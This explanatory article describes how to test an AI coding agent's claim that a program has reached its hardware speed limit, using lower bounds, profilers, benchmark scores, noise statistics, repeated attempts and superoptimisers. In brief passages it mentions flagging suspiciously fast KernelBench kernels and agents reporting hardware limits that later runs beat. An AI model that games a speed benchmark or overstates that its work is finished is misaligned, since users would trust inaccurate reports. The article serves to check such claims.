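4. The whole product takes n³ steps, so it needs about n³/(M√M) stretches. At 2M reads each, that makes 2n³/√M reads.

The table applies this to the 4,096-by-4,096 product on a hypothetical machine with the H100's bandwidth and room for about a million (2²⁰) numbers in fast memory.

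| Assumption about the traffic | Data moved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each number travels once | 0.10 GB | 0.03 ms |
| Smith and colleagues' bound | 0.26 GB | 0.08 ms |
| Simple loops | at least 137 GB | at least 41 ms |

The last row uses a result from *Automated Derivation of Parametric Data Movement Lower Bounds for Affine Programs* (2019). When a matrix doesn't fit into fast memory, plain nested loops must move at least n³ numbers, whatever the order of the loops. An agent that tried all six orders would find memory saturated every time and might report 41 milliseconds as the hardware limit. Smith and colleagues describe a program that comes close to their bound. It keeps a square block of the result in fast memory, here 1,023 numbers on a side, and finishes it before starting the next.

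Even this bound applies only to the ordinary method of multiplying matrices. Smith and colleagues assume n³ separate multiplications, two levels of memory and no calculation done twice. Savage points out in the lecture notes *Memory Hierachies II* that Hong and Kung's theorem applies to particular patterns of calculation, not to every algorithm that computes the same result. Researchers had to find a separate bound for Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices in fewer steps.

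### Proved minimum or best known

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are matrices, so a program can apply it again to the blocks of a larger matrix. A 4-by-4 matrix consists of four 2-by-2 blocks, so two rounds of Strassen's method take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the standard method.

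For matrices of complex numbers, the best known method of this reusable kind needed 49 multiplications until 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found one that needs 48. Although 49 had been the best known count for more than fifty years, nobody had proved that it was necessary, so a "minimum" running time calculated from it would have been unproven. There is still no proof that 48 is necessary.

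AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers even to multiply matrices of real numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for them within weeks. The number of other operations has also kept falling. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (March 2026) needs 284 additions and similar small operations, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (September 2026) needs 204 of them.

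A program that does fewer multiplications is not always faster. For a single pair of 4-by-4 matrices, the September method takes 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, or 252 in all, while the school method takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 in all. The September method takes fewer operations only when a program applies it recursively to large matrices. If the recursion continues down to single numbers, the method takes about 16% more operations than the school method for matrices of size 256 and about 13% fewer for size 1,024.

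The 0.14 milliseconds for the 4,096-by-4,096 product assumes the school method's 137 billion operations, so it is not a proved minimum. One round of Strassen's method would save an eighth of the multiplication time, or 0.017 milliseconds, but it adds 18 additions and subtractions of matrices half the size. If each of these went through main memory, they would take about 0.135 milliseconds in total, eight times the saving. Fusing them with the multiplications would reduce that time. In practice, 0.14 milliseconds is hard to beat on an H100 because of the time it takes to move data.

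### Parts the agent may not change

An agent often has permission to edit only part of a program. Amdahl's law gives the resulting limit. If a share p of the baseline time is spent in code the agent may change, and the agent makes that code s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the speedup stays below 1 ÷ (1 − p). Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and the agent may change code that accounts for 80 of them. Making that code ten times faster leaves 20 + 8 = 28 seconds, a speedup of about 3.6×. Even if that code took no time at all, the program would still take 20 seconds, so the speedup can't exceed 5×. Williams and colleagues describe the law in its original setting, where the fixed part is the code that can't run on several processors at once.

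The law assumes that the fixed part always takes the same time, so the ceiling it gives can be too low. Suppose the 20 seconds are spent on 1,000 calls to a database library that the agent may not edit. If half the calls repeat an earlier request, and the rules allow the program to store the answers, the agent can halve the number of calls without editing the library. The fixed part drops to 10 seconds and the ceiling rises to 10×. Code that can't run in parallel may also have an equivalent that can, as with code that sums a billion numbers.

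### What to check in a bound

An agent's own calculation needs checking even when it looks careful. Huang and colleagues asked Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to work out lower bounds for 270 KernelBench tasks directly from the code. It got 96 of 100 right for single operations, but only 19 of 50 for larger sections of neural networks. Twenty of its 46 wrong answers were off by more than a factor of ten.

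Huang and colleagues' tool uses a language model only to translate the program into a simpler form. The tool runs both versions and compares their outputs, and ordinary code does the counting. They report that no kernel has run faster than a bound the tool calculated, but they warn that a wrong translation could pass if the test inputs don't expose it.

Whoever calculated the bound, these are the assumptions to check:

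- Which operations does it count, and does the answer depend on all of them? Hari and colleagues found a KernelBench task that multiplies two matrices, takes the largest value in each row and then subtracts the average of that single value from itself. The result is always zero, so a program can skip the multiplication entirely. A calculation that looks only at the sizes of the arrays can't detect this, and it also misses savings from repeated or compressible data.
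- Which bytes does it count, and where does the data start? Data already in a cache arrives faster than main memory could deliver it. *KernelShift* therefore uses the bandwidth of the cache level that holds the data. The bound should also leave out any intermediate result that a fused program could keep on the chip.
- Which precision does it assume? The KernelBench tasks store 32-bit numbers, but Hari and colleagues allowed their agents to calculate with fewer bits. To catch suspiciously fast kernels, they compared times with a bound for 16-bit arithmetic, because a 32-bit bound would have flagged honest programs.
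- Which hardware units does it include, and at what speed? In an example from Huang and colleagues, two fused matrix products take at least 0.82 microseconds on the PCIe version of the H100, with arithmetic as the limit. That implies a peak of about 102 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's sheet gives 51 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on that version and, without sparsity, 378 trillion for TF32. At the TF32 rate, memory would be the limit and the bound would fall to about 0.49 microseconds. The clock matters as well: Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, fix the clock of their B200 accelerators at 1,500 megahertz, and a bound for that speed doesn't hold for a chip allowed to run faster.
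- Which rules does it take as fixed? If the agent assumed that it may not change the algorithm or the data layout, reuse saved answers or lose a little accuracy, the instructions should say so.

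## Measuring the gap and finding what fills it

When a program takes 10 milliseconds and the lower bound is 2, an engineer has to find out where the other 8 milliseconds go. Engineers usually profile the program, identify the bottleneck, and then compare the rate the program achieves there with the hardware's peak. If the rate is far below the peak, the program is using that resource inefficiently. If the rate is near the peak, the program can still get faster by doing less of that work, so the engineer has to check whether the task needs all of it.

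### From 9.52 to 1.95 milliseconds

PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes cooperating agents that follow this order. In its main example, they speed up a kernel that multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows and 1,048,576 columns by a vector on an H100. The matrix takes up 4.3 gigabytes, and the kernel uses each number in it only once, so the kernel needs at least as long as it takes to read the matrix from memory. The SXM version of the H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, which makes the minimum 1.28 milliseconds.

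The first version took 9.52 milliseconds, and the profiler showed that it reached only 18.5% of peak memory throughput, the resource that mattered. Throughput was low because each thread needed so many registers, the tiny stores that hold the numbers it is working on, that few threads could run at once. Those few could not request data fast enough to keep the memory busy. Using fewer registers cut the time to 6.80 milliseconds, and two further changes to how the kernel loaded its data cut it to 6.20 and then 4.03. Finally, the agents stopped dividing the matrix into tiles and gave each small group of threads a single row, which cut the time to 1.95 milliseconds.

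Without profiler data, the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached only 3.20 milliseconds in eight rounds and never tried the one-row design. But that run followed a single line of search, while KernelAgent had four workers searching in parallel, so the profiles may not account for the whole difference.

The final kernel could still be about 1.5 times faster if the 1.28-millisecond bound is right, but the profiler's percentages suggest that this bound is too low. Reading 4.3 gigabytes in 9.52 milliseconds means a rate of 0.45 terabytes per second. If that is 18.5% of the peak, the peak is about 2.4 terabytes per second. The 6.80-millisecond version, which reached 25.8%, gives the same figure. PyTorch describes the hardware only as an H100, and versions of that chip differ in memory speed. With a peak of 2.4 terabytes per second, the bound rises to about 1.76 milliseconds, and the final kernel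 is within 11% of it. This estimate assumes that the 9.52-millisecond and 6.80-millisecond versions each read the matrix only once.

On 100 KernelBench tasks, PyTorch reports that its kernels reached 89% of "roofline efficiency", which is the higher of arithmetic throughput and memory throughput, each measured by a profiler as a percentage of its peak. This shows how busy the hardware is, not how close the program is to the least possible time. A kernel that reads all its data twice at 89% of peak bandwidth takes twice as long as one that reads it once at the same rate, but gets the same score. Unused capacity can also wrongly suggest that a program could be faster. Huang and colleagues give the example of softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and spends most of its time on memory traffic. A profiler would show plenty of unused arithmetic capacity, but no softmax program could use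 it.

### What the common counters show

GPU utilisation is the best-known measure of how busy a GPU is, but one of the least informative. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines it as the percentage of time during which one or more kernels were running. But a kernel may use only a few of the GPU's many multiprocessors. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a GPU cluster, points out that a job on one of an A100's 108 multiprocessors can show 100% utilisation. The researchers recommend a counter called SM activity, which would be below 1% in that case.

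Even a GPU with work on every multiprocessor may be getting little done. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), high utilisation can also come from kernels that are stalled or waiting for memory or each other. The table lists the common counters, with definitions mostly from *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025).

| Counter | What it shows | What it leaves open |
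|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time with at least one kernel running | How much of the chip the kernel uses, and how fast it runs |
| Memory utilisation, from the same tool | Share of time in which the GPU read or wrote memory | How much data it moved |
| SM activity | Average share of multiprocessors that have work | Whether they are calculating or waiting |
| Achieved occupancy | Average number of thread groups in flight on each multiprocessor | Whether those threads make progress |
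| Instructions per cycle | How many instructions each multiprocessor issues | Whether the instructions do useful work |
| Pipe utilisation | How busy one type of arithmetic unit is | Whether the task needs that arithmetic |
| Memory bandwidth utilisation | Data moved, as a share of the peak rate | Whether the data had to move |

Timelines have the same weakness as the first counter. NVIDIA notes that the standard timeline in its Nsight Systems profiler shows when kernels are running but doesn't directly show how many multiprocessors are busy.

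The last two counters come closest to a comparison with the hardware limit, but even at a reading of 100%, some of the work may be unnecessary. For example, the shop's C script kept eight cores busy with comparisons that a hash table would have avoided.

Code is sometimes slow because of something in a different part of the program. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes how highlighting a finished block of code on Anthropic's claude.ai website could freeze the page for about a second. The slow step was matching text patterns. A single em dash or curly quotation mark anywhere in a reply made the browser's JavaScript engine store the whole reply in a wider format, which slowed the matching. A twenty-line change fixed the problem, but an agent that looked only at the matching code could have concluded that it was already as fast as possible.

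### HeyGen's video decoder

In June 2026, HeyGen, which makes AI video software, reported that Claude Code had sped up the decoder of Wan 2.2, an open video model, until it reached the limit of the hardware (Somov, 2026, *Auto-Optim*). The decoder turns the model's internal data into video frames. HeyGen published this account to promote the method, but the code is public.

| Version | Seconds | Speedup |
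|---|---|---|
| Original, in 32-bit arithmetic | 14.47 | 1.00× |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 8.42 | 1.72× |
| Kernels launched as one recorded sequence, with a change to the convolutions | 7.42 | 1.95× |
| PyTorch's compiler added | 6.64 | 2.18× |
| Caching rewritten so that the compiler can fuse the whole block | 4.82 | 3.00× |
| Final adjustments | 4.79 | 3.02× |

The agent got stuck at 6.64 seconds. It tried one compiler setting after another, and each changed the time by a fraction of a percent. Its own profile already showed that bookkeeping on the host processor kept breaking the program into fragments, which left the compiler little to fuse. Without pointing this out, Somov's team added a rule that changes below 1% count as noise, and that after two such gains in a row the agent must make a structural change aimed at whatever took the most time in the profile. A few experiments later, the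 agent rewrote the caching, and the time fell to 4.82 seconds.

A version 1.38 times faster was possible on the same card, so the plateau at 6.64 seconds was not the limit. In the NumPy task that PerfAgent solved, the standard profiler had not shown the bottleneck, but in this case the agent had the information it needed and kept adjusting settings anyway.

At 4.79 seconds the agent stopped again, with budget left. Somov writes that it had "hit the hardware floor, and it knew it." The evidence is that GPU utilisation was 99.8%, that nearly all the time went on convolution kernels, and that the compiler had fused the simpler steps between them. (A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image, multiplying and adding at every position.)

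This evidence supports the narrower claim that little time is left to save outside the convolutions. If the GPU was idle for 0.2% of the run, closing the remaining gaps between kernels would save about 10 milliseconds, and fusing the simpler steps has removed the problem behind the first plateau. But the evidence doesn't show how fast the convolutions run. Kernels that used 30% of the chip's arithmetic capacity could produce the same 99.8% figure. Somov doesn't report an arithmetic rate or memory throughput, or name the counter behind the 99.8% figure.

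Two other facts lend the claim a little support. HeyGen's engineers had earlier reached about the same speedup in 105 experiments they steered by hand. But the rules the agent followed came partly from that work, so both searches may have missed the same improvements. A second agent also re-ran the final program and measured 4.758 seconds, which confirms its speed but doesn't show that it can't be made faster.

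These measurements would settle the question:

- **The number of operations in the convolutions.** It follows from the sizes of the layers. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 4.79 seconds is enough for about 4,700 trillion. If the decoder needs only 2,000 trillion, arithmetic alone would allow it to run more than twice as fast.
- **The data each convolution has to move.** In 4.79 seconds the memory can deliver about 16 terabytes. Memory may limit some kernels and arithmetic others, so someone should calculate the limit for each kernel and add up the results.
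- **How busy the matrix circuits are while the convolutions run, and at what clock speed.** *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines these two readings to estimate how much of its peak arithmetic rate a GPU achieves, without any change to the program.
- **The time of the slowest convolutions compared with other implementations.** One faster kernel for the same sizes would disprove the claim.
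- **A version in 8-bit arithmetic.** The peak rate is twice as high, and HeyGen's rules accept any output that matches the original video within a set tolerance. If an 8-bit version passed that test, a limit calculated for 16-bit arithmetic would not apply.

If the first two showed that the convolutions run close to their combined limit, the claim would hold for 16-bit arithmetic and the standard way of calculating a convolution, provided the decoder needs all of those convolutions.

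### Speed-of-light scores

SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark from Edward Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA, uses speed-of-light scores to rate kernels for 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. The limit for each problem comes from the tool Huang and colleagues describe, which applies the roofline calculation to NVIDIA's B200 accelerator and assumes that the program fuses every step it can. One problem multiplies two matrices and adds a third. Moving its 126 megabytes of data takes about 0.016 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second, and the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so the limit is the longer time. A kernel may not be able to reach the limit, because real chips may slow down due to heat or a cap on power.

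The score compares the kernel's time T with a baseline time B and the limit L:

score = (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds closes half the gap and scores 0.67. One that takes 60 scores 0.83, and one that takes 200 scores 0.25.

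Speedup alone is a poor guide to how much faster a kernel could still become. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between how much faster an agent's kernel was than the PyTorch reference and how far it was from the limit. Some kernels were ten times faster than the reference and still more than ten times slower than the limit. The room left after a threefold speedup depends on how inefficient the reference was. A kernel that cuts the time from 30 microseconds to 10 can't improve further if the limit is 10, but it could still become ten times faster if the limit is 1.

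Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran its multi-agent system on all 235 problems for three weeks. In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, Lin, Modi and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 1.38× over PyTorch code that a single agent had already optimised. The system beat this baseline on 149 problems and more than doubled its speed on 45 of them. The median score was 0.56, which they say leaves significant room for improvement. They blame a shortage of computing power, since hundreds of problems and agents shared 27 GPUs, but they report no run with more GPUs.

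A score of 0.56 means that the kernel has closed about 21% of the gap between the baseline and the limit. It doesn't show how large the remaining gap is, so working out the headroom also takes the baseline and limit times. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond, the kernel takes 8.1 milliseconds and might become eight times faster. If the baseline takes 1.2 milliseconds and the limit is the same, the kernel takes 1.16 milliseconds and can become at most 16% faster.

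For one problem, from a model that uses 4-bit numbers, Cursor reports a score of 0.58 and a speedup of 1.39×. A kernel with that speedup would score 0.58 even if the limit were zero, so the limit must be far below the kernel's time, probably by a factor of ten or more. This is a rough estimate because both figures are averages over several input sizes. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, the system reached 86% of the speed of NVIDIA's own library, so a program about 16% faster already exists.

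Scores from different sources may not be comparable. NVIDIA's agents had a median score of 0.732 on the same benchmark, compared with Cursor's 0.56, but the two scores used different baselines. A score of 0.5 stood for the plain PyTorch reference in NVIDIA's calculation and for code that an agent had already optimised in Cursor's.

A kernel near its limit can also make little difference to the whole program. One of Cursor's attention kernels scored 0.9722 and was 1.84 times faster than an expert-tuned version. In SGLang, software for running language models, it cut the wait for the first word of a reply by only about 3%, because this operation takes up 2–5% of that stage. By Amdahl's law, a 1.84-times speedup on 5% of the time should save about 2.3%. The difference may come from inputs on which the kernel gained more, or from measurement noise.

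### How noise hides gains and creates plateaus

The same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. Other programs compete for the machine, the chip changes its clock speed as it warms up, and data from an earlier run may still be in a cache. When an agent's changes save only a percent or two, it can end up keeping or rejecting them because of this variation.

Suppose single timings of a program vary with a standard deviation of 2%. The agent finds a change that makes the program 1% faster and times each version once. There is a 36% chance that the faster version will appear slower and the agent will discard it. With 100 timings of each version, the 95% confidence interval (the range of speedups that fits the measurements reasonably well) extends about 0.55 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a 1% gain would usually be distinguishable from noise.

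An agent that accepts only speedups above a threshold can stop making progress while substantial gains remain. Ten changes that each save 1% would together cut the running time by nearly 10%, but an agent with a 2% threshold would reject all ten and find no further improvement. It can avoid this by testing several small changes together.

Lucky timings can create a plateau too. Suppose the agent tries 20 changes to a program that don't affect its speed, times each once and records the fastest result. On average, that result will be about 9.63 seconds, although the program still takes 10. If the agent then finds a real improvement that cuts the time to 9.8 seconds, a single timing of the new version will beat the record only about one time in five, so the agent will probably reject it. The agent can prevent this by timing the current best version again alongside each new one, alternating between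 the two.

The last step of HeyGen's run may have been noise. It cut the time from 4.82 to 4.79 seconds, or 0.6%, which is below the company's own 1% threshold. The second agent's timing of the same program differed from 4.79 by slightly more than that. Somov advises fixing the random seed so that chance differences are not mistaken for speedups, but this keeps only the calculation the same, and the machine's timing can still vary.

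Taking more timings reduces random variation but not errors that affect every run in the same way, such as those caused by data left in a cache. SOL-ExecBench therefore clears the cache before every measurement, fixes the clock speed and allows only one job on the GPU at a time. In each of three separate trials, it runs the kernel ten times to warm up and then measures 50 runs. PyTorch averages 100 timings after more than a second of warm-up, and uses a lock so that no two agents measure on the same GPU at once.

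### Counting instructions instead of timing

Some quantities are the same, or nearly the same, on every run, so an agent can use them to judge small changes without repeated timings. Anthropic used this method in August 2026, when its engineers and Claude spent two weeks speeding up claude.ai and the Claude desktop app. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and Issac G., 2026), the company's own account, reports that thirteen delays users experience, such as opening the site or sending a message, became 3.1 times shorter on average. On a fresh load of the website, the time until a user could type fell from 3,085 to 550 milliseconds at the 75th percentile, meaning that three-quarters of loads took no longer than this.

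Ordinary timing was too noisy to decide which code changes to accept, according to Help Net Security. For code that could run outside a browser, Claude proposed counting processor instructions with Valgrind, a tool that runs a program on a simulated processor. With the JavaScript engine in a predictable mode, one run was enough to compare a new version with a stored count. Instruction counts were not available inside the browser, so Claude suggested using counts of events such as function calls and page layout recalculations there. On one heavily used piece of code, instructions fell by 48% and running time by 78%. An automatic check then rejected any change that raised the count again.

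An instruction count is only a stand-in for running time. Cutting instructions by 48% would make the code 1.9 times faster if every instruction took equally long, but running time fell by 78%, which is 4.5 times faster, so the instructions Claude removed must have been slower than average. The count can also overstate a gain, because removing instructions that the processor would have carried out while waiting for memory saves no time. And if an agent rearranges data so that the next item is already in the cache, the program can become much faster with the same number of instructions. An agent that watched only the count would see no progress and might report a limit. Anthropic's headline figures come from timings on users' own devices before and after the sprint.

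The sprint's targets also turned out to be much too modest. Before it began, the team listed about twenty projects, Claude estimated how many milliseconds each would save, and the team added up the estimates to set its targets. The team met twelve of the thirteen targets by the third day. The estimates covered only the ideas already on the list, and much of the later gain came from projects that Claude proposed during the sprint. An agent told to stop at the original targets would have stopped working on twelve of the thirteen delays by day three.

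## Testing the claim by further attempts

For many programs, nobody can calculate a lower bound close enough to the current running time to settle whether a faster program exists. The claim can then be tested by trying to write a faster one. Each failed attempt makes the claim somewhat more credible. It makes sense to start with the attempts that take the least effort and continue for as long as a speedup would be worth the effort of the next attempt.

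### Attack the argument

The reader can ask the agent for its argument in a single message. The answer should include the resource that is fully used, the calculation that shows this, and everything the agent treated as fixed. If there is no calculation, the agent has probably run out of ideas. For each assumption, the reader can then check whether the rules require it and consider what a program without it would look like.

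A published claim about sorting shows how much this can achieve. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, presented AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that searches for short machine-code programs. It found one that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The paper also claimed a brute-force proof that no shorter program exists. A month later Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published two shorter programs and a faster one, each of which drops an assumption:

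- **The program has no loops.** A loop can use the same instructions twice, and Neri's version with a loop has 14.
- **The program only copies and compares numbers.** Neri's 15-instruction version has no loops or jumps. It makes all three comparisons, packs the three yes-or-no answers into one index, and looks up in a small table where each number belongs.
- **Fewer instructions take less time.** Neri also wrote an ordinary C version, which the compiler gcc turns into 18 instructions. It ran 1.25 times as fast as AlphaDev's program on an AMD processor and 1.29 times as fast on an Intel one.

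An agent's argument is likely to contain unstated assumptions of the same kind. A user can give a second session the code and the argument, and ask it to list the assumptions and find a permitted program that violates one.

### Start again without the conclusion

The next step is to run the same agent again in a fresh session, with the earlier conclusion removed from the instructions, shared notes, code comments and project history, because agents sometimes adopt an earlier agent's conclusion. Measured times and the list of failed experiments can stay.

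A new session is more likely to find a different design if it starts from the original code rather than from the previous session's code. In *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, Smith ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times on a file compressor, to make its files smaller rather than to make it faster, and cleared the model's context each time. In each run the model made one set of changes and reported that it was finished, yet later runs kept finding improvements, at about $4 a run. However, the first run used a standard compression method called LZSS, and the other nine all extended it because each started from the previous run's code.

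Restarting helped in a small test in *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026). On two tasks, an agent worked until it stopped, then summarised what it had tried and why it had stopped. A fresh session took over the code and the summary. All eight second sessions made the program faster, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48, even after reading why the first session had stopped. The test doesn't show whether hiding the summary would have worked better, because all eight had it. The second sessions also added to the budget, so a longer first session might have done as well.

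A second session can also stop far short of what is possible. On one of the two tasks, a data engine, the best second session brought the total speedup to 3.9×, but a single run of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had reached 23.2× on the same task in the benchmark's main experiment. Cui and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Change the model or the harness

A different model may find optimisations that the first one missed. On his blog minimaxir, the data scientist Max Woolf describes telling OpenAI's Codex to cut the running time of Rust code to 60%, then giving Claude Opus the same instruction. He reports that Codex often makes the code 1.5 to 2 times faster, and that Opus then speeds up the optimised code by more than that. Two of his libraries became six times faster in total. These are one person's measurements, and he does not describe giving Codex the second turn, so part of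 the gain may come from making a second attempt rather than from changing models.

The relay test included that comparison, though with only eight sequences. It used Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.7. When Claude Code went second, it gained 1.38× to 2.48×, whether it continued its own work or the other agent's. When Codex went second, it gained 1.02× to 1.35×. Which agent went second seems to have mattered more than whether it was different from the first.

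Changing only the harness can help too. On a text-processing task, Cui and colleagues measured a 23.5× speedup for Opus 4.7 in the OpenCode harness and 1.04× for the same model in Claude Code. They ran each setup once, so chance may explain part of the gap. None of the seven combinations of model and harness came first on more than four of the benchmark's 12 tasks.

Several agents together can succeed on far more tasks than any one of them. Vaughan's *The Performance Optimisation Measurement Problem* summarises a July 2026 paper in which Chen, Sun and colleagues examined ten public submissions on each of 450 optimisation tasks. At least one submission matched or beat the reference speedup on 85.3% of the tasks.

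A newer model can also succeed where older ones failed repeatedly. In *What happened in december 2025 or how I got a 40x speedup?* (2026), the programmer mliezun describes giving various models the same prompt over 15 months, asking them to speed up the interpreter for a small programming language. Earlier models achieved little, but with the models of November 2025 the speedup reached 40×. The earlier failures did not show that the interpreter had reached its limit, so an important claim is worth retesting when a much stronger model comes out.

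### Force a different design

Agents tend to refine the design they already have, so the next attempt should rule out one of that design's main choices. For example, the shop could have told its agent to find the shared addresses without comparing every customer with every subscriber.

A change of data layout can remove a memory limit that looks solid. Suppose a program adds up one 8-byte field from ten million records of 64 bytes each, stored one after another. Memory usually delivers data in blocks of 64 bytes, so the program has to fetch every record whole:

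10 million × 64 bytes = 640 megabytes, or 6.4 ms at 100 gigabytes per second

If the program stores that field in an array of its own, it fetches only what it needs:

10 million × 8 bytes = 80 megabytes, or 0.8 ms

An agent that did not consider changing the data layout would find memory fully busy at 6.4 milliseconds and report a hardware limit. The eightfold gain is possible only if the rules allow the program to keep its data in the new layout, because rearranging the records on every run would require reading them all again.

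A different language or library can help in the same way. Woolf had agents write a search tool in Rust, and after a few rounds of optimisation it was as fast as NumPy. He then told Opus to use BLAS, a family of heavily tuned routines for matrix arithmetic. On a Mac, the tool became up to five times as fast as NumPy for single searches.

If nobody has a particular design in mind, the agent can look for work to eliminate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sped up the company's model-serving code by looking for work that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel.

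A new design needs some attempts set aside for tuning, because its first version is often slower than a well-tuned old one. Suppose the current program takes 4 seconds, and a new design takes 6 seconds at first and 2 after tuning. An agent that keeps only changes that make the program faster will discard the new design before tuning it.

### Compare with the best known program

Running a faster published program for the same task, such as a library, a competition entry or the code behind a research paper, shows that the claim is wrong. Looking for one is quick, though adapting it can take longer than another agent run. Woolf's agents had already optimised their program for gradient-boosted trees, a common prediction method, when he compared it with an existing Rust library and found that the library was four times faster. Without that comparison, he might have believed that little was left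 to gain. He told Opus 4.6 to win on every benchmark, and the agents' version ended up 1.1 to 1.5 times faster than the library.

The two programs have to run on the same machine. Vaughan reports that Chen and colleagues re-ran GSO's 102 reference solutions on four types of cloud machine, and only 39 gave a valid speedup across all four.

Beating the best human result doesn't show that a program has reached a limit, since the human may have spent little time on it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that most benchmarks for optimising AI training algorithms have no human baseline, or one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work.

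### Search every short program

For very short pieces of code, a tool called a superoptimiser can try every possible program. *Souper* (2017) presents one with three parts: a search procedure, a cost function that says which program is better, and a verifier that checks whether two programs do the same thing. The idea goes back to Henry Massalin in 1987. As *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020) explains, Massalin's tool tried combinations of a subset of the machine's instructions, shortest first, until one did the same job as the original. This order makes the result a proof, because the search has already ruled out everything shorter when it reaches its first correct program, as *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) points out.

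The number of programs grows so fast that this works only for a handful of instructions. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, searched for the shortest programs that sort three or four numbers. They allowed four types of instruction: copy, compare, and two kinds of copy that depend on the last comparison. Each instruction names two registers. Sorting four numbers takes five registers, one of them spare, so there are

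4 × 5 × 5 = 100 possible instructions, and 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ programs of 20 instructions.

At a billion programs per second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10²³ years. Ullrich and Hack avoided most of that work without losing any solution they needed. They dropped a partial program as soon as it had overwritten every copy of one of the four numbers, since no later instruction could recover it. They also treated two partial programs as one if both left the registers in the same state for each of the 24 possible input orders. With such shortcuts, the search took two weeks and found no correct program of 19 instructions. They had already found correct programs of 20 instructions, so 20 is the minimum.

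That proof covers only programs built from those four types of instruction, and it leaves out the instructions that load the numbers from memory and store them back. For three numbers, the same method gives a minimum of 11 instructions. Adding three loads and three stores makes 17, which is AlphaDev's figure. Mankowitz and colleagues' claim therefore appears to be correct for the instructions they searched, but it was false as worded because it covered every program.

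The proof also concerns program length, not running time. Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three numbers and could time them all to pick the fastest. But a longer program can be faster, as Neri's 18-instruction version shows, and a search limited to the shortest programs would never test longer ones.

If a search skips candidates because they look unpromising, its failure doesn't prove that no faster program exists. Ullrich and Hack tried such a shortcut, and at its most aggressive setting it kept only 222 of the 5,602 solutions. They turned it off for the proof. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) introduced STOKE, which explores programs by making random changes, in *Stochastic Superoptimization*. It can handle longer code than an exhaustive search, but they state that the method "sacrifices completeness". When Ullrich and Hack gave STOKE working programs for sorting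 three numbers, it never shortened them to the 11 instructions they knew were possible.

These tools are most useful for a short inner loop that takes up much of the running time. *Survey on Instruction Selection* (2013) recommends a related method, which uses a logic solver to find optimal code, for the same kind of loop because the method's running time can grow exponentially. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) notes that superoptimisers generally work on fixed fragments of a program. Even a proof that a loop is as short as possible doesn't show that the program needs the loop.

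### What a run of failures is worth

When every attempt fails, the number of failures limits how likely such an attempt is to succeed. Before starting, someone has to decide what counts as success, for example a correct program at least 5% faster than the current one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability is 5%:

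p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With a higher p, such a run of failures would have been less than 5% likely.

| Failed attempts | 95% upper limit on the chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

These limits are weaker than they may look. If each attempt has a 26% chance of finding a faster program, ten more attempts have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The limits also apply only to this agent's attempts, so a chance of zero would mean either that no faster program exists or that this agent can't find it.

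Ten failed runs of one model are weaker evidence than ten failed attempts by different people. The runs share the same training, so they will all fail if the model has not learned the necessary trick or always misreads the profile. The formula can still describe that model's chance of success with that prompt if the runs share no notes or code, but it doesn't apply to other models or to human experts.

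The OpenHands runs in the PerfAgent study show how much failures can cluster. A single run matched the expert on 19.6% of GSO tasks. If every task had offered the same chance, five runs would have matched it on

1 − 0.804⁵ ≈ 66%

of them. The actual figure was 26.5%, because the runs mostly failed on the same tasks. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the same calculation predicts 78%, and the actual figure was 68%.

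Running the same model again eventually stops helping, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of an agent's claims to have reached a limit are true. In another quarter of cases, a faster program exists and each attempt has a 50% chance of finding it. In the last quarter, a faster program exists but depends on an idea the model never has. After one failed attempt, the chance that the claim is true rises from 50% to 57%. It is 67% after ten failed attempts and still 67% after a thousand, because the model fails every time in the last group.

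Now suppose a second model has the missing idea in half of those remaining cases and, when it has the idea, also succeeds in half of its attempts. If ten attempts by the second model also fail, the chance that the claim is true rises to 80%.

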